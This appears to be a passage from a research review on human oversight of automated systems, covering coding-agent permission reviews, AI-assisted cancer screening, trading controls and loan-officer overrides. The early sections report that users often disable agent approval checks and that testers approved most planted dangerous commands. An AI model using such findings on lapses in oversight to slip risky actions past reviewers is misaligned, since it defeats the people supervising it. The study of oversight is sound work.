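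A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. One reviewer rejects all 20, plus 280 harmless ones because they would prefer a different approach. Another rejects 300 harmless requests and approves all 20 dangerous ones. Both approve 97 percent. A reviewer who rejected only the 20 dangerous requests would approve 99.8 percent and, judged by approval rate alone, would look more careless than either.

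Dangerous requests seem to be rare. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use, the company's own AI model classified only 0.8 percent of actions as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure covers many kinds of agent besides Claude Code.

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans and 3 percent of its individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user can reject one without finding an error in it.

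The users' settings are better evidence that they tire of being asked. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of those who used the agent from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Some of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, let the agent do almost anything. The approval rate therefore leaves out many of the actions that received the least oversight.

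### More freedom and more interruptions

In the February study, experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among new users to about 9 percent among experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasting about 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets this as a shift towards active monitoring.

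Part of the increase in interruptions would occur even if nobody watched more closely. Users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, but those who have turned off approval requests have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small, and even experienced users left about 91 percent of turns uninterrupted.

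Users do not always interrupt an agent because they have caught an error. The most common reason, in 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent when the user had enough help to carry on alone. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

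### A planted dangerous command

Researchers can plant errors to find out what reviewers miss. For a test published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked with an AI agent in an environment built for the test, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it.

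The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 16 percent). The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The sample is too large for chance to explain such a low rate, but the test conditions might. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had little reason to check carefully. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests they rejected, so it is unclear whether they read the commands and misjudged them or approved nearly everything without reading it.

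The decline over the session is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the timing of that command at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. That group may also have been too small to give a precise rate. If it contained 100 people, an observed rate of 5 percent would be consistent with a true rate from 2 to 11 percent.

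Even a real decline may not be caused by fatigue. Fifty harmless requests are evidence that the next one will be harmless, so even a fully alert tester has a reason to check less. Giving some testers a break would help to distinguish the two explanations, because tired testers should improve afterwards, while those who had learned that requests are usually safe should not.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the test to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. The company also chose the task, the testers' working conditions and the dangerous commands, all of which affect the rate. The test is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands they could have stopped, but 13.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of how many they stop in their own projects.

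Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in this test, rotation would at best restore the early detection rate of 17 percent, and about five in six dangerous commands would still get through. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and if that feedback included careless approvals, later agents could learn that the approved actions were acceptable.

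### How developers check an agent's work

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most gave it small tasks and reviewed the result. They noticed trouble from crude signs, such as a task that ran unusually long. A user can interrupt an agent for being slow without having followed what it was doing, so these interviews may not conflict with Anthropic's picture of experienced users who monitor actively.

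The developers took shortcuts in their reviews. Besides trusting test results, many judged the work by the plan they had agreed with the agent. They assumed that the agent had followed the plan, but an agent can depart from a plan after the user has approved it. If Claude Code users judge work this way, that would help explain why they reject so many plans. Developers also skimmed summaries and lists of functions instead of reading the code.

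Some developers trusted the agent most when they were working on things they knew little about. One had delivered a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line but could say only that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. But both agents could misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, much as one shadow on a scan can mislead both a radiologist and an AI system.

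The developers checked more when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, because colleagues made decisions based on that developer's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When a developer asked an agent to fix one problem, it might change something else, so the developer had to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which fits the view that checking takes time and effort. Most of the developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and worried little about the cost of running agents, so their habits may not be typical.

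### More cancers found at screening

Permission logs record decisions but not their consequences. In medicine, researchers can follow patients to find out what a screening programme missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that did this after randomly assigning 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI.

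Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, according to Lund University, the system used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and it marked suspicious findings for them. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the detection rates in the table, which come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

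| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The share rose mostly because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have appeared more than two years later, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it does not show whether the earlier diagnoses saved lives.

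Because the women were assigned at random, the trial is strong evidence that the AI-supported procedure caused the higher detection rate. But it tested the whole procedure, including the decision about how many radiologists read each scan. It does not show how often radiologists caught the system's errors, or how well they would read scans without the system after years of using it.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

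Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among doctors who had worked with AI. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

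Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The study had no comparison clinics without AI, so it is harder to rule out other changes as the cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the clinics began using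 AI. Busier doctors may search less carefully whether or not they have used AI.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods. But they were so rare that the study could have missed a rise or fall of nearly half.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

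| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, their rate was not reliably different from their original rate, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A fall as large as the Polish study's best estimate (0.69 times the original odds) is therefore unlikely, but a smaller fall is possible.

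The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing detectable from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where much of the Polish decline could have occurred.

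Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of practice to lose a skill. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the system's marks and searched less actively on the days without them. Asking them to point out every adenoma in recorded colonoscopies would help to distinguish the two explanations. Doctors who had lost the skill would do worse than before, but those who had only changed their habits might not. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from those of season and workload by having clinics introduce it on randomly chosen dates and comparing them with clinics still waiting for it.

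### Better with AI, worse without it

AI can raise the average result even if doctors become worse at catching what it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a small reading test with ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that an AI system had missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent when they worked alone but 39 percent when they worked with the system.

Suppose radiologists working alone find 74 of 100 cancers. An AI system marks 80 of the 100, and the radiologists confirm 76 of those. They find only 8 of the 20 it misses, when they would have found 14 of them working alone. Their total rises to 84, but they now overlook 12 of the cancers the system missed instead of 6. A trial that reported only the total would not reveal this over-reliance on the system.

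A loss of unaided skill does harm when the system is unavailable. In a hypothetical clinic, doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before AI was introduced. They now find them in 34 percent on days when the AI is on and 22 percent on days when it is off. If the AI is on half the time, the average is still 28 percent, and it rises only if the AI is on more often.

The same loss can make AI look more helpful in a trial than it is. If researchers compared the imaginary clinic's days with and without AI, even with patients assigned at random, they would report that AI raised detection by 12 percentage points. Only 6 of those points are an improvement on the clinic's old rate, and the other 6 arise because the doctors now perform worse without AI than they used to.

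## Financial trading

Computers now place most trades on financial markets, too quickly for a person to approve each one. A large order can move the price against the trader who places it, so a trading algorithm often splits this *parent order* into many small *child orders* and sends them out over minutes or hours. High-frequency trading programs exploit brief price differences and may hold shares for only a fraction of a second.

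Baxter and Cartlidge describe human traders as mainly setting strategies and monitoring how the programs carry them out. Some firms also have teams that only monitor. Citigroup's London business had one team to watch the orders its own traders sent through its algorithms, and another to look for signs of a disorderly market.

### Limits and kill switches

Before orders reach an exchange, firms automatically check them against *pre-trade limits* on price, size or the firm's total exposure. A *hard block* stops any order that crosses a limit, and the trader cannot override it. A *soft block* displays a warning that the trader can override. A *kill switch* immediately cancels all of a firm's orders that have not yet resulted in trades.

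A hard block works even when nobody is watching, as long as someone has set a sensible threshold. A soft block works only if the trader takes in the warning. A kill switch works only if somebody notices the problem and decides to use it, and it cannot reverse completed trades.

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls against orders that exceed preset capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms trade. Its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup lists a kill switch, pre-trade limits and real-time monitoring among the requirements for algorithmic trading.

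### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in SMARS, the program that split its orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to old code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight moved the function that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and did not retest Power Peg.

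In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg, so on the eighth server the signal started that old code, which no longer had anything to stop it.

The first warnings came before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody had the job of reading them, so it would be misleading to call this complacency. The SEC does not report how many other automated emails the same people received, so it is hard to say how much these stood out.

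When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. SMARS sent millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening but had trouble finding its source, because the account it appeared in also held positions from elsewhere. Their monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the position exceeded it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit.

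Staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old code on those servers too, and further orders activated it. The SEC found that this made the problem worse but did not estimate how much it added to the loss.

Removing newly installed code is a natural response when a system malfunctions, but here it was based on a wrong diagnosis. Knight's technology staff could have disconnected SMARS without diagnosing the fault, but the firm had given them no clear guidance on when to do that. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute during the incident.

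A simple automatic check might have made their judgement unnecessary. The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a crude comparison would have revealed the fault.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, but they are more reliable than early explanations based on market data. Baxter and Cartlidge, writing before the SEC published its order, favoured the theory that Knight had released test software by mistake.

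### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell shares worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the order but looked at only one figure. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by their price. A data feed was unavailable, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected amount. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value.

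A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, without scrolling. One of these, at the bottom of the list, was meant to flag baskets worth more than $100 million, but it gave no value for the basket because of the missing data.

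The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The poor design of this list does not explain that click. Neither regulator reports whether the trader read the figure. Someone who had just seen the number they expected may have treated the last box as a formality.

Traders may also have learned to dismiss the pop-up. After an incident in 2020, a trader on the same desk said it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Internal auditors reported that year that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Citigroup therefore could not tell whether traders were dismissing useless warnings or important ones.

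The FCA reported what happened to the basket at each stage.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to sell when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

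The hard blocks stopped 56 percent of the basket by value, and the soft blocks stopped none of it. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the rest. The sales might have been much larger if the algorithm had not been set to spread them over the rest of the day. They coincided with a sharp fall in several European markets, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

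A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire basket. Citigroup had introduced one at its New York desk in 2013, but not at its London desk. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

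The monitoring teams did not catch the error either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader sent the basket. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not escalate them. Its staff were calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

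The trader discovered the error partly by luck. At 09:07, 11 minutes after sending the basket, the trader opened a risk report to check a junior colleague's work. The report should have shown a positive exposure of just over $1 billion, but it showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30.

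### A machine's error or a person's

The failure at Knight was an automation error, although a technician's mistake helped to cause it. SMARS did something nobody intended, and the staff had to notice and stop it. At Citigroup, the trader made the original error, and the algorithm sold what it had been told to sell. Automatic controls and other people let part of the mistaken order through.

The Citigroup trade included one automation error, the wrong figure in the value field, and the trader made a commission error by accepting it. But the trade is poor evidence of how well people catch an algorithm's mistakes, because the algorithm itself was working as designed.

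An earlier incident at Citigroup is a clearer example of an automation error. In May 2021, an exchange noticed that the firm was sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup stopped the orders 18 minutes later, after sending 1,066,493. At a constant rate, that many would have taken about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

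The PRA reported that Citigroup's monitoring staff did not identify the problem because they received no alert. Four months earlier, the firm had switched off a check it considered redundant. A software bug also disabled the check for duplicate child orders, which should have generated the alert. Staff could not have caught the problem by paying closer attention to alerts, but a separate count of outgoing orders might have revealed it.

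People sometimes do limit the damage. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a leading index of US shares fell by about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of the loss within 20 minutes. The authorities later cancelled trades made at extreme prices. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) reports that exchanges without a trading floor had to undo more than 15,000 trades. The New York Stock Exchange, which had kept people on its floor alongside its algorithms, did not have to undo any.

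Beunza and Millo credit the floor staff's ability to interpret what was happening and enforce trading norms. The staff also traded manually when the market opened and closed, which may have kept them in practice. But exchanges differ in their rules and customers as well as their staffing, so comparing one day's trading cannot show how much of the difference was due to the staff.

### Giving people their own trading robots

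An experiment can compare markets that differ only in whether people have algorithms. *Humans in Charge of Trading Robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) reports the first such experiment in which participants could launch, halt and replace their own trading robots. The 137 participants, most of them in groups of eight, traded a single share over 15 periods. After each period the share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents, and after the last it was worthless. Its true value was therefore $7.50 at the start and fell by 50 cents each period. In earlier experiments, people in this kind of market often pushed the price far above that value, creating a bubble.

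Each robot followed a simple rule. One kind posted offers to buy or sell at prices its owner chose, and the other accepted other traders' offers when they met the price its owner had set. Participants with robots could also trade by hand. The researchers expected less mispricing with robots, because people would have to think ahead when choosing one.

| Rules for robots | Sessions | Average gap between price and true value | Robots launched per period |
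|---|---|---|---|
| No robots | 4 | 179 cents | none |
| Could halt and replace them at any time | 7 | 172 cents | 11.2 |
| Could not halt them during a period | 3 | 209 cents | 4.7 |
| Could not halt them, and paid a penalty for not using one | 3 | 161 cents | 8.0 |

The differences in mispricing were not statistically significant, and bubbles were as large and frequent with robots as without them. The experiment had so few sessions that it could have missed a moderate effect.

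In the first ten periods, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling was wider in the sessions with robots, which made trading more expensive. Sudden price jumps and crashes were also more common early on, but only the sessions with a penalty had significantly more of them than the manual sessions. The evidence is therefore stronger against compulsory robots than against robots in general.

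Asparouhova and colleagues attribute the early crashes to participants' failure to coordinate their strategies. In one session, participants launched 35 robots in the first period, although only five were active at any moment. They quickly stopped robots and tried others, and the price swung widely as they did.

Participants who could halt their robots at any time did so often, an average of 9.4 times per period, or 84 times for every 100 launches. The paper's claim that participants halted about a third of the robots they deployed is based on dividing the number of halts by the number of orders the robots sent, rather than by the number of launches. In a regression, participants who launched more robots earned more, as did those who made a larger share of their trades by hand. Neither measure was significantly correlated with earnings by itself, so this is weak evidence that combining robots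 with manual trading increases earnings.

The experiment measured market outcomes and how people controlled their robots, but not whether they could detect planted faults. The robots followed their owners' instructions, so an owner who halted one might only have changed their mind.

Baxter and Cartlidge describe an experimental market in which a programming bug made robots trade at prices far from the market's natural level. Nobody noticed until the researchers analysed the data afterwards. Because the bug was an accident, the episode provides no detection rate. Researchers could measure one by planting a similar bug in some participants' robots and recording which participants halted them.

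### What traders report

Incident reports can include mistakes too small to interest a regulator. In *Human factors in financial trading*, Leaver and Reader (2016) collected 750 reports over two years from staff at an energy trading company, using a method they call the Financial Incident Analysis System (FINANS). Staff described each incident in their own words, anonymously if they wished, and a researcher then assigned it to one or more of six categories, such as situation awareness, teamwork, and slips and lapses. Each category had subcategories, one of which was attention.

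Leaver coded all 750 reports and Reader coded half of them independently. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Kappa was 0.78 overall, 0.72 for situation awareness and 0.57 for attention, so the coding was fairly reliable for broad categories but less so for specific causes. If both coders found a situation awareness problem in about half the reports, they would agree by chance half the time, and a kappa of 0.72 would mean that they agreed on 86 percent of reports.

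They found situation awareness problems in 382 incidents, or 51 percent. Attention was a factor in 213, or 28 percent of all incidents. The paper's figure of 56 percent is the share of situation awareness cases. Slips and lapses were more common than situation awareness problems, at 61 percent, and included 185 typing mistakes.

These figures do not show how often traders missed an automation error. In one attention problem, for example, a person entered a trade's price and volume the wrong way round, a human error that a system might catch. Leaver and Reader classed 70 percent of the incidents as near misses, which the company's controls detected and corrected. In 40 incidents, about 5 percent, they recorded that the system's controls had failed to work properly, for example by not promptly reporting that someone had exceeded a limit.

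The reports came to about 1 percent of the company's trades, but the true error rate is probably higher. Staff reported only the incidents they knew about and chose to disclose, and mistyped prices are easier to recognise and admit than poor decisions. The figures also come from a single company.

### No measure of automation surprise

None of these studies directly measured automation surprise among traders, so they provide no estimate of how common it is. FINANS had no category for it, and the robot experiment did not ask participants what they expected their robots to do. Baxter and Cartlidge say the failures at Knight and in the Flash Crash have elements of the automation surprises seen in aviation, but they did not measure how often traders are surprised or what surprises them.

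## Lending and investment advice

A lender can take months to learn that a loan was a mistake, whereas a faulty trading algorithm can lose millions of dollars in minutes. A model typically estimates how likely an applicant is to repay and recommends granting or refusing the loan. A loan officer then accepts or overrides the recommendation. By the time a borrower misses a payment, the officer may have judged hundreds of other applications.

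Even an officer who hears about every outcome can misjudge whether overriding the system was right. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 otherwise. It is worth granting only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. An officer who overrides ten refusals and sees eight of the borrowers repay may feel vindicated, but the lender has gained $8,000 on those eight loans and lost $10,000 on the other two.

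### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

A lender sees defaults only among the people it lends to.

| Model's recommendation | Officer's decision | What the lender later learns |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Refuse | Grant | Whether the borrower repaid |
| Grant | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, researchers could follow women after a clear scan and count the cancers that appeared later. A lender cannot do the same kind of follow-up on an applicant it turned away. If an officer refuses 50 people whom the model would have accepted, the lender cannot tell whether the officer prevented 50 defaults or lost 50 good customers.

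When an officer grants a loan that the model would have refused, the lender sees the outcome but has nothing to compare it with. Suppose the model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants, but the officer lends to 200 of them and 180, or 90 percent, repay. The officer chose well if only 70 percent of the 1,000 would have repaid, but no better than chance if 90 percent would have, in which case the model was too strict. To find out, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the people it normally refuses, which could be expensive.

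### Loan officers with the final say

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI model make all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought in loan officers because it wanted to reach more small businesses, for which information that is hard to record as data probably matters more. The model analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

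The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers granted in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. The data leave out every AI refusal that the officers upheld, because Chinese privacy rules do not allow the company to keep information about refused applications. The 61 percent is therefore not the share of the AI's refusals that officers overrode.

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
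|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The researchers compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the lender would have earned by following the AI. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan for the AI's. The officers increased profit by an average of 0.21 percent of the amount borrowed, but they reduced it on about 43 percent of loans.

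### What the lender would have earned anyway

The estimate of the AI's profit depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions, as their worked example shows. The AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent interest, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that people borrow in proportion to their limit, so under the AI's limit this borrower would have drawn 50,000 and the lender would have made 3,491. On that assumption, the officer added 2,442 yuan to the lender's profit.

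But the AI's limit would also have allowed the borrower to draw the full 100,000. If the borrower had done so and repaid in the same pattern, the AI's higher interest rate would have earned about 6,982 yuan, so the officer's decision would have cost the lender about 1,049 yuan. The researchers defend their assumption by showing that borrowing rose almost in proportion to the limit across the sample. However, officers may give higher limits to people who want to borrow more, in which case the limit did not cause the extra borrowing.

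The result also depends on the interest rate used in the calculation. For loans the AI would have refused, the researchers assume the company would have lent the money to other customers at the previous month's average rate. Their April 2026 draft contains tables that appear to come from an earlier calculation, which applied the AI's recommended rate to every loan. In those tables, the officers' average contribution is −0.50 percent. The study therefore does not establish whether the officers raised or lowered profits on average.

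Liu (2026), in a discussion also titled *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. If an officer doubles the recommended loan and a borrower who could have managed the smaller one defaults, the calculation treats the smaller loan as a default too, which hides much of the harm the officer did. Chen and colleagues found similar results after excluding loans in default, but this removes the cases that worry Liu. Chen and colleagues could not study how officers affected the risk of losing the money lent, because the company nearly always recovered it.

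Liu also asks how often officers refused applicants whom the AI had accepted. The company told the researchers that this was rare, but the paper gives no count. Liu suggests that these refusals would matter little if they made up less than 5 percent of cases, but would call for more caution at 20 to 30 percent.

### Local knowledge and personal ties

The study gives better evidence about when overrides go wrong. The officers' contribution was about 1.0 percentage point lower when they came from the same province as the borrower. It was 0.7 points lower when they were behind the usual pace of approvals, which was shown on a large screen in the meeting room. It was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher when their notes contained *soft information*, facts that are hard to turn into data, such as a son's willingness to help repay the loan.

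The researchers also tried assuming that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the AI's limit. The losses linked to shared origins and peer pressure shrank but remained statistically significant. Only one of the five measures of soft information still had a clearly significant effect. The losses at busy hours and around holidays, which the researchers attribute to mental fatigue, were no longer clearly significant. The evidence that pressure and personal ties impair officers' judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that local knowledge improves it.

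Some of the labels are also debatable. The researchers treat an officer's request for documents that the AI has already processed as a sign of algorithm aversion. But an officer who suspected that the AI had misread a financial statement would make the same request, and checking for such errors is part of the job.

In July 2024, the company began judging officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number of loans they approved. The loss linked to shared origins fell from 1.6 to 0.3 points, but the loss linked to peer pressure rose from 0.6 to 0.9, and the loss at busy hours rose from zero to 0.6. The new policy may not have caused these changes, because the company separated its approval and sales departments at about the same time and had no comparison group.

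Other studies also suggest that people are more useful for considering information a model lacks than for reanalysing the data it has. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that a machine-learning model substantially outperformed loan officers at processing recorded financial and demographic data. In a field experiment on credit between businesses, Costello, Down and Mehta gave half of the lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation. According to Chen and colleagues, those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others did, especially with private clients that had no social media accounts.

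### Random review at LendingClub

The US online lender LendingClub selects some borrowers at random for verification, which lets a person review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* uses this random selection to compare reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles, so it does not have to estimate what would have happened without a reviewer.

Human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, even after the researchers accounted for the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that the reviewers had recognised risks the AI missed, although a higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay.

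LendingClub chose borrowers for review at random, so those it chose should have been no riskier on average than the others. Their higher average rate therefore looks like general caution, which the borrowers paid for. The useful information is in how rates differed among the reviewed borrowers. In principle, a lender could keep that information and remove the general caution by reducing all the reviewed rates by the same amount.

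The researchers suggest that reviewers interpret the same information differently from the algorithm. Reviewers may also raise rates because they are unsure about the AI's recommendation or because their own interests differ from the lender's.

### Overriding a model that contradicts itself

Loan officers who override a model more often do not necessarily make better decisions. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which only some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu of Arizona State University, who worked on the experiment, says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that evaluators who saw the factors did not disagree much more often, but they chose better cases in which to disagree.

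The evaluators' overrides helped most when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the information it highlighted. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting a long record of punctual repayment. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly refused fewer good applicants, without a significant increase in loans that went bad.

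This finding is more useful than general advice to be sceptical, because a contradiction gives the evaluator a reason to doubt a particular case. But an algorithm that reads an applicant's income with an extra zero will give a consistent explanation for its wrong recommendation, so an evaluator who looks only for contradictions will miss the error.

Lu gives no figures in the interview, so readers cannot tell from it how large the improvement was. He also does not explain how the researchers knew which refused applicants would have repaid, and the claim about wrongful refusals depends on that.

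Explanations also helped in a related experiment at an Asian microloan company. In *1 + 1 > 2*, Lu and Zhang report that evaluators made much better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias. The researchers think it made evaluators reconsider their first judgement and notice patterns they had overlooked.

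### Hiding part of the score

A lender can also change how much of the model's output the officer sees. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to judge simplified versions of real applications whose outcomes were already known, so the researchers could score refusals as well as approvals. Some specialists saw no AI score, some saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and others saw only whether that estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 percent.

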